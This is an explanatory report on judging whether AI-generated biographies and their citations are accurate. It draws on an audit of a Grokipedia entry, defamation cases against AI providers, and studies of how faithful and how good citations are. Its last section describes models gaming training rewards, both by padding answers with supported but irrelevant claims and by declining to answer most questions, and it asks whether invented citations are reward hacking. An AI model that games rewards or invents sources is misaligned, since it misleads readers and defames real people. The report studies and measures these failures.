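A useful test is to exchange the roles in the claim and give the judge both versions with the same page. A page about the scandal can't support both "Hood reported the bribery" and "someone reported Hood for bribery". If the judge accepts both, a person should read the source. The test doesn't work for relationships that go both ways, such as marriages and many arguments.

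### An audit of one Grokipedia entry

Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*, found several of these errors in Grokipedia's entry about him and went through the disputed passages one by one in a January 2026 blog post, *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*. Two of the stories he discusses concern Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who pleaded guilty to a false statement charge after altering an email, and John Durham, the special counsel who investigated the FBI's Trump–Russia inquiry.

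The table is based on Savage's descriptions of the entry and its sources, with verdicts that use the labels for judging support by hand.

| Claim in the entry | Cited source | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Review* challenged Savage's interpretation of the Clinesmith case | Footnote 43, a reply to Savage by its writer Andrew McCarthy | McCarthy calls some of Savage's criticisms "overwrought" but concedes the main one | Misleading, with the roles reversed |
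| McCarthy accused Savage of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement in a *Times* article of 30 July 2020 | The articles described in the entry | Neither article exists | Invented event |
| The *Washington Examiner* demanded that Savage retract his coverage of Durham | The articles described in the entry | None of them exist, and it was Savage who had asked the *Examiner* for a retraction | Invented event, with the roles reversed |
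| Savage's book *Power Wars* shows bias in favour of the Obama administration | A 2017 blog post by the law professor Charlie Dunlap | Dunlap regrets that the book covers military lawyers so briefly | Not mentioned |
| Savage examines Republican administrations more closely than Democratic ones | None | | No citation |
| Savage drew accusations of harsher treatment by noting how little Durham's inquiry had achieved | Durham's 2023 report | It doesn't mention Savage | Not mentioned |
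| The same claim | A 2022 CNN column | It cites Savage's analysis of a Durham court filing favourably | Not mentioned |

All four real sources are on the right subject, so they would pass a check of links and relevance. Footnote 43 is the most misleading. Savage had criticised McCarthy's articles, and McCarthy replied that Savage was "quite right to call me on it". A reader who saw only the entry would think McCarthy had criticised Savage.

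Two of the verdicts are debatable. McCarthy did dispute some of Savage's points, so "misleading" fits the first claim better than "contradicted". Dunlap called the book "essentially a polemic", which a lenient judge might accept as evidence of bias. But Dunlap was complaining about the missing military lawyers, and he added that he didn't think Savage was biased against them. The post doesn't accuse Savage of favouring Obama's policies.

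This account comes from Savage, the subject of the entry, who has an obvious interest in how it reads. Anyone can check his descriptions of the four real sources and the entry by opening the sources and an archived copy of the entry. Confirming that the other articles never existed is harder, although finding no trace of them in each publication's archive would be good evidence. Savage also chose which passages to discuss, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the table. He found the basic facts of his life accurate, and thinks the errors came from the system searching too hard for conservative criticism of him. His explanation fits the pattern, but a single entry isn't enough to establish the cause.

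In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, an update dated 1 February 2026, Savage described what it took to correct the entry. A reader using a pseudonym sent Savage's blog post to Grok and asked it to fix the errors. Grok refused, partly because the entry's subject had published the post and no independent source confirmed it. Requiring independent confirmation is reasonable as a general rule, but independent sources are unlikely to report that a made-up article doesn't exist.

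The reader then disputed a single claim and attached a press release from the US Department of Justice. It showed that Clinesmith's plea agreement dated from 19 August 2020, so an article published on 30 July could not have quoted it. Grok deleted the passage. Savage made further requests himself and got most of the other false claims corrected or removed.

Lawfare found that Grokipedia had approved or implemented 76.5% of factual corrections before it stopped processing requests in April 2026. After that, new requests went into a queue that no automated system was handling.

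The plea agreement shows how dates can expose an invention without anyone having to prove a negative. An evaluator can put every dated event in a biography, and the publication date of every source, on one timeline and look for events in an impossible order. The timeline can also show that a biography has merged two people, for example if its subject graduates before his birth date. It won't expose an invented event with a plausible date, so the evaluator should also look for the original document when a biography describes an article, a lawsuit or a conviction.

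### Claims that have gone out of date

Suppose a 2019 newspaper article reports that prosecutors charged Wrede with taking bribes. A year later, they drop the case. In 2026 a model writes "Wrede was charged with bribery in 2019" and cites the article. The article fully supports that sentence, but the sentence is misleading because it leaves out that the case was dropped. No check limited to the cited page can find this problem, because the outcome is in a different article.

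The evaluator therefore has to search for the outcome of every accusation, whether or not the cited source supports it. The evaluator should record that outcome separately, for example as "supported, but later dropped". Otherwise the support score would mix whether the citation is good with whether the biography is fair.

Claims that someone holds an office they have since left are easier to find, as long as the judge knows the dates. The judge often receives only the claim and the text of the page, without dates. Adding both dates should prevent many of these errors. For example, the claim becomes "In December 2026, Tomas Wrede is city engineer of Tampere", and the source is labelled "an article published in May 1995". A simple program can also list every present-tense claim whose newest source is over a chosen age limit, so a person can look for a successor.

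The answer being checked can change, as can its sources. By February 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT described Hood differently, and older ones gave an error message when asked about him. An evaluator who had saved only the cited pages would no longer have the original answer to compare them with. Encyclopedias that models cite also change. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so an evaluator can recover the text from a given day. PolitiFact noted in 2025 that Grokipedia had no feature for viewing past edits.

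### What courts have decided so far

The first case to reach a judgment in the United States was about a summary that didn't match its source. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary wrongly stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reported that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

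Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that it counted against Walters that ChatGPT warned users it could be wrong and that the journalist admitted he hadn't believed its summary. The court did not find that the summary was accurate.

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is at a much earlier stage. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware court's opinion of 24 July, lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of assault and of violating a restraining order, and that he abused an ex-wife, who doesn't exist. Starbuck also alleges that the AI invented its sources.

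Judge Adams let the case proceed without deciding whether any of this is true, although Google doesn't argue that the statements are accurate. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had decided only after seeing evidence about the warnings and the reader. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people receiving false statements came from Google's AI. Adams accepted the figure as possible at this stage, but the AI's answer would be a poor source for a biography.

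On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content and not mere search results, so Google is directly liable for false statements in them. The court granted most of the injunction sought by two related publishing companies, which had complained that an overview linked them to subscription scams. The publishers argued that the overview had mixed in information about other firms, which is the Dick Hanley problem with companies instead of people. Google answered that customers had also complained online about the publishers themselves.

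By then Google's overview had changed, and the new text warned readers not to confuse the two businesses. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also held that Google was able to check an overview against its sources, which is a form of attribution evaluation.

The Munich ruling may not be final. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court refused an injunction over AI-generated content (LG Berlin II, 2026), but that case was a trade mark dispute about imitation perfumes. Neither case was about a person. The Munich judges did not apply European data protection law because it covers only people, so an individual in the publishers' position might have a further claim.

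One pending American case, *LTL LED v. Google*, directly concerns whether citations support a statement. A solar company alleges that an AI answer falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the complaint also alleges that the cited sources didn't support the statement and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the company is right.

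yam News followed five disputes over AI statements, including those of Walters, Starbuck and Hood, and found that no court had awarded damages in any of them by 15 November 2026. Hood had dropped his plan to sue, mainly because of the cost. Lawsuits are therefore a poor measure of how often models make damaging errors, since most people who find one probably can't afford to go to court.

### Grading errors by harm

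Like FActScore, the other scores described so far count an invented conviction the same as a wrong birthplace. Suppose two models each write 100 biographies of 30 claims, and 90 of each model's claims are unsupported. Both score 97%, so someone choosing between them by score would miss that the first model's errors are all birthplaces, dates and job titles, while the second's include 12 invented crimes, each about a different person.

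An obvious remedy is to give serious errors more weight:

weighted score = 1 − (*m* + *ws*) ÷ *N*

where *m* is the number of minor errors, *s* the number of serious ones, *w* the weight of a serious error and *N* the total number of claims. If a serious error counts as ten minor ones, the second model scores 93%. If it counts as a hundred, the model scores 57%. Nothing in the data shows which weight is right, and with any fixed weight a model can make up for an invented crime by adding enough correct trivia.

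It is better to leave the ordinary score alone and report serious errors beside it. Three grades should be enough:

| Grade | What a false claim of this kind could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Mislead a reader without changing what they think of the person | Birthplace, middle name, title of an early work |
| Substantial | Change what a reader thinks of the person's career or private life | Invented prize, wrong employer, credit for a colleague's work |
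| Serious | Cost the person a job, a relationship or their safety | Crime, abuse, fraud, serious illness, extremist ties |

The evaluator should grade how serious an error in each claim would be before anyone judges whether the source supports it, because annotators may grade a claim more harshly if they know it is false. The grades also show how many serious claims each model makes, so the evaluator can tell whether a model with few serious errors is accurate or rarely covers difficult subjects. Someone who knows the biography should review the grades, because context can change them. A wrong birthplace is usually minor, but it could be serious for a politician whose citizenship is in dispute.

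The wording of an accusation matters too. Starbuck's list includes accusations of assault and a conviction for it, and both belong in the top grade even though a conviction is worse. An accurate report of an accusation that omits the later acquittal also belongs there. Defamation law makes a similar distinction between kinds of statement, and Adams notes that Delaware doesn't require a plaintiff to prove special damages for certain categories.

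Serious errors are best counted by person, for example "12 of 100 biographies contained an unsupported serious claim", so that one merged identity can't dominate the result. Recording the cause of each error also helps, because a merged identity, a reversed role and an invented event need different corrections.

If none of 100 biographies contains a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A system that writes about a million people could then make serious errors about up to 30,000 of them.

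## What a citation that passes the check does not show

Even when every cited page supports its sentence, the check doesn't show whether the model used any of those pages to write the biography.

### Whether the model used the source

A support check can't detect post-rationalisation, where a model answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees. To look for it, Wallat and colleagues altered the documents. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer.

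1. The model answered a question from five short Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it said nothing about the question.
3. The model answered again, with the altered passage among its sources.
4. If the phrase came up again, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

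The phrase came up again in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in the worst of three set-ups, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the original source was still among the passages and the model could have used it, then added a careless second citation. It does show that a matching phrase on a page about the right subject is often enough to attract a citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated an existing test with an added control and got a much lower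 figure, about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test. For example, an evaluator could change George Harrison's birth year from 1943 to 1941 everywhere in the retrieved pages, then ask for the biography again. The model used the pages if it writes 1941 and relied on memory if it writes 1943. The evaluator discards the case if the model gives both years or neither. The evaluator must control what the model reads, so an outsider can't easily run the test on a commercial chatbot. A model might also reject 1941 because it recognises the mistake, even though it would have used an accurate page.

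Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to see what makes it cite. They asked it short questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" Each question appeared twice, once with a one-sentence document containing the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

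The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After each copy, they measured how likely the model was to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence. If that likelihood changed, the copied part had some influence on whether the model added a citation.

Many parts of the model had some influence, and an important early step linked "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that the process that determines whether it cites may be separate from the one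 that produces the answer.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed, because the experiment didn't trace how the model produced its answers. The unrelated sentences were also chosen at random, so a document with the matching name nearly always supported the answer too. To separate the two, the test would need documents that mention Uganda but not its capital. In biographies, this case matters most because a page about the right person often lacks the claim.

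The results may not extend far beyond one small model and short factual questions. Making the parts of the model that encourage citation 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations on the short questions. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

A reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim there arguably has no reason to care how the model arrived at it. People also look up sources for things they already know, and this doesn't make their footnotes any worse. Saxena and Gaur's advice to attach citations after drafting fits this view.

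Wallat et al. and van Dort and Heuss think faithfulness matters because many readers don't open the source or can't judge it. A patient may trust an answer about drug interactions because it cites a medical paper, even if the model never used the paper. The citation then gives the patient unjustified confidence in how the model reached its answer.

For biographies, the first view seems stronger whenever someone checks the cited page, because most claims about a life are short and easy to confirm. Faithfulness matters more for claims nobody checks. A model that writes from memory and then looks for matching pages may do well on a biography of a Beatle, but that is weak evidence of how it will do on a town councillor who doesn't appear in its training data.

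### Whether the source is any good

Grokipedia's article "Clinton body count" cites the conspiracy site InfoWars for a sentence about what the site has published on the deaths of people connected with the Clintons. The sentence could easily pass a support check because it describes what InfoWars itself published, but an encyclopedia shouldn't rely on InfoWars.

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis measured how common such sources are. They collected nearly all of Grokipedia in October 2025 and compared 883,858 articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. They took their source ratings from Wikipedia editors' list of 880 frequently discussed websites.

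| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The ninefold difference in the last row is partly due to article length. Grokipedia had about twice as many citations, so each article had more chances to include one to a blacklisted site. As a share of citations, blacklisted sites were less than four times as common on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

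It's also a little unfair to judge Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list, but Grokipedia's sources did worse on a separate set of scores that combines ratings from several groups of experts. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's sources also tended to be worse in articles about members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, so the overall quality of either encyclopedia's sources is still unknown.

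Grokipedia has changed since then. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles from September 2026, choosing subjects whose Wikipedia articles had been revised most often. In this sample, Grokipedia had 258 citations per article, compared with Wikipedia's 337. About 27% of Wikipedia's citations were to academic work, compared with about 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was almost five times as high on Grokipedia.

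Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified sources by type, not by quality, and a tweet can be the best source for what someone tweeted. An evaluator of biographies could also record each source's type beside the support verdict. A court record and an anonymous blog may both support the claim that Wrede, the invented engineer, was convicted of fraud, but a reader should know which one the model cited.

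**Circular sources.** Grokipedia sometimes cites the output of Grok, the model that writes it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations between the chatbot and users of the social network X. One is cited for a sentence about a food contamination scandal in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and its answer included the claim. The source does support the sentence, but it is only an earlier answer from Grok.

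Circular citation would spread if another chatbot cited Grokipedia. Before Charlie Savage's entry was corrected, a chatbot could have repeated the entry's reversed account of his dispute with *National Review* and passed a support check by citing the entry. Someone might then quote the chatbot on a website, which would look like a second source.

Counting sources doesn't help if they all rely on the same original. At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, so their agreement with Wikipedia confirmed very little. For any serious claim, an evaluator should trace the citations back to a document that doesn't depend on the others, such as a court record or an interview. If the citations lead back only to a chatbot's answer, the claim has no independent source.

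### What the biography leaves out

Suppose one of Wrede's bridges collapsed and an official inquiry blamed his calculations. A biography could cover his education, his firm and his years as city engineer, cite a good source for every sentence, and never mention the collapse. Its citation recall, citation precision and factual precision would all be 100%. Each score is a proportion of what the model wrote, so leaving out the collapse doesn't lower it.

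F1@*K* penalises short answers, but only by counting supported claims. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, *K* was 20 for biographies, so a footballer's biography with twenty supported match results would get full marks for recall even if it left out that he went to prison for match-fixing.

A better test starts with a list of the key facts of the person's life. Two people can each draft a list from obituaries, reference works and official records, then settle their differences before the model writes anything. The score is

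key-fact recall = (listed facts that the biography states correctly) ÷ (all the facts on the list)

This is unrelated to citation recall. The nearest precedent is the list of needed facts in BioKaLMA.

It helps to score favourable and unfavourable facts separately. The table shows three imaginary biographies of Wrede, scored against a list of seven favourable or neutral facts and three unfavourable ones.

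| Biography | Supported claims | Key facts | Favourable or neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 20 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Hostile | 20 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 |

The balanced biography is the worst of the three by precision alone. The total number of key facts still doesn't distinguish the flattering biography from the hostile one, but the last two columns do.

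The list can also show whether the citations are attached to the facts that matter. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer cited sources for the title and the word "novel", but not for "three months", the duration the user had asked for.

Choosing the facts takes judgment, and a list taken only from Wikipedia would treat Wikipedia's omissions as correct. The evaluator also has to ask every model for answers of roughly the same length, since a two-sentence answer has no room for ten key facts. For private people, the list shouldn't include illnesses or old minor offences, or a model would lose marks for respecting their privacy.

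Even a biography that includes every key fact can mislead through emphasis. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared a few entries on politicians and had the impression that Grokipedia gave more prominence to controversies than Wikipedia did, though they haven't tested whether this holds across the site. For example, the introduction to Grokipedia's entry on the US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentions the backlash over her description of Israel as a "racist state". An evaluator could test for differences in emphasis by recording which key facts appear in the introduction and how many words each one gets.

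### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use an automatic score to train a model, by rewarding it for answers that score well. The model can then learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Amatya and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in several of the training methods they reproduced.

One method, FactGRPO, bases most of its reward on

*S* ÷ (1 + *T*)

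where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *S* is the number that web searches support. One supported claim earns 0.5 and thirteen earn 0.93. An honest "I don't know who that is", with no claims in it, earns nothing.

When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, the model wrote about garden designers in general and received a reward of 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and received 0.67. These answers came from a training run that left out the method's separate reward for relevance. That reward adds at most 0.1, and in a second run that included it, answers with more off-topic claims still received higher rewards.

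Amatya and colleagues describe this padding as the model exploiting its reward. The reward clearly favors padding, but their experiment doesn't show that training on it produced more padding. Among the trained versions that wrote at length, the FactGRPO version had the smallest share of biographies with supported but irrelevant claims. They also ran only about a tenth of the original training, and the average reward hardly rose.

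The one-sentence biographies with the highest precision are a similar case. They came from FAITH, a method developed on short factual questions. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 while the model was learning to imitate short example answers. This happened before the reward was used, so the reward didn't cause it.

The clearest example comes from a third method, KnowRL, which uses short questions instead of biographies. Part of its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds.

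Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of KnowRL on 500 questions. Its score, which counts only the questions it tried to answer, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Declining may often have been the right choice, but the model hadn't become better at answering.

**Rewards for citing.** Rewarding a model for including sources could do more damage if nobody opens them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether such a reward explains why models invent citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, and the stand-in here is an answer that looks well sourced.

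Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source.

Twelve open models answered every question. They came from three families, each at four stages of training, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. Each model answered under four prompts:

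- the plain question
- a request for at least two citations
- permission to admit uncertainty
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources

The works cited in the 43,200 answers were checked for existence using academic and legal databases, then an LLM judge with web search. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Plain question | Asked for citations |
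|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Later training stages | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The change in invented citations when models were asked for citations therefore differed by 47.8 percentage points between the base and later-stage models. Length explains only part of the rise in the later-stage models, since they invented citations about 45% of the time when asked for a long answer. The base models' figure was low because they mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations, not because they were careful. The gap was still 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models, although one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, now invented more citations when asked for them.

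One of the main predictions failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards encourage invention, training would increase it most on questions with real but obscure sources, where the incentive to produce a convincing fake is strongest. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7% between the first and last stages, but not clearly faster than on questions with well-known sources. The twelve-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

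Naboulsi also trained a simple judge that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and their format, and did not check whether the works existed. It scored the finished assistant's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%. A careless reward of this kind would therefore encourage more citations rather than more convincing ones.

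The study answers the question in its title with "possibly, but not proven". The results could also come from models following instructions, because a model that has to name two sources from memory may invent them to comply. The timing also counts against the reward explanation. Most of the increase had happened by the second stage, where models learn by imitating example answers, and the later stages that use preferences or rewards added less.

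The rates are approximate. Naboulsi, working alone, checked citations by hand and found that about 78% of those the process had labelled as invented were invented. The originally registered procedure gives a gap of 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

The models in Naboulsi's study had no web search, so the study covers sources that don't exist but not real pages that fail to support a sentence. Counting citations without reading them would reward both, but Naboulsi didn't test this. Testing it would require training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for the number of its citations and the other for citations that a judge had checked.

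The second copy could still learn to produce the kinds of unsupported claims that its judge wrongly accepts. Its developers would need a different judge and some checking by hand to find out whether its citations had really improved.
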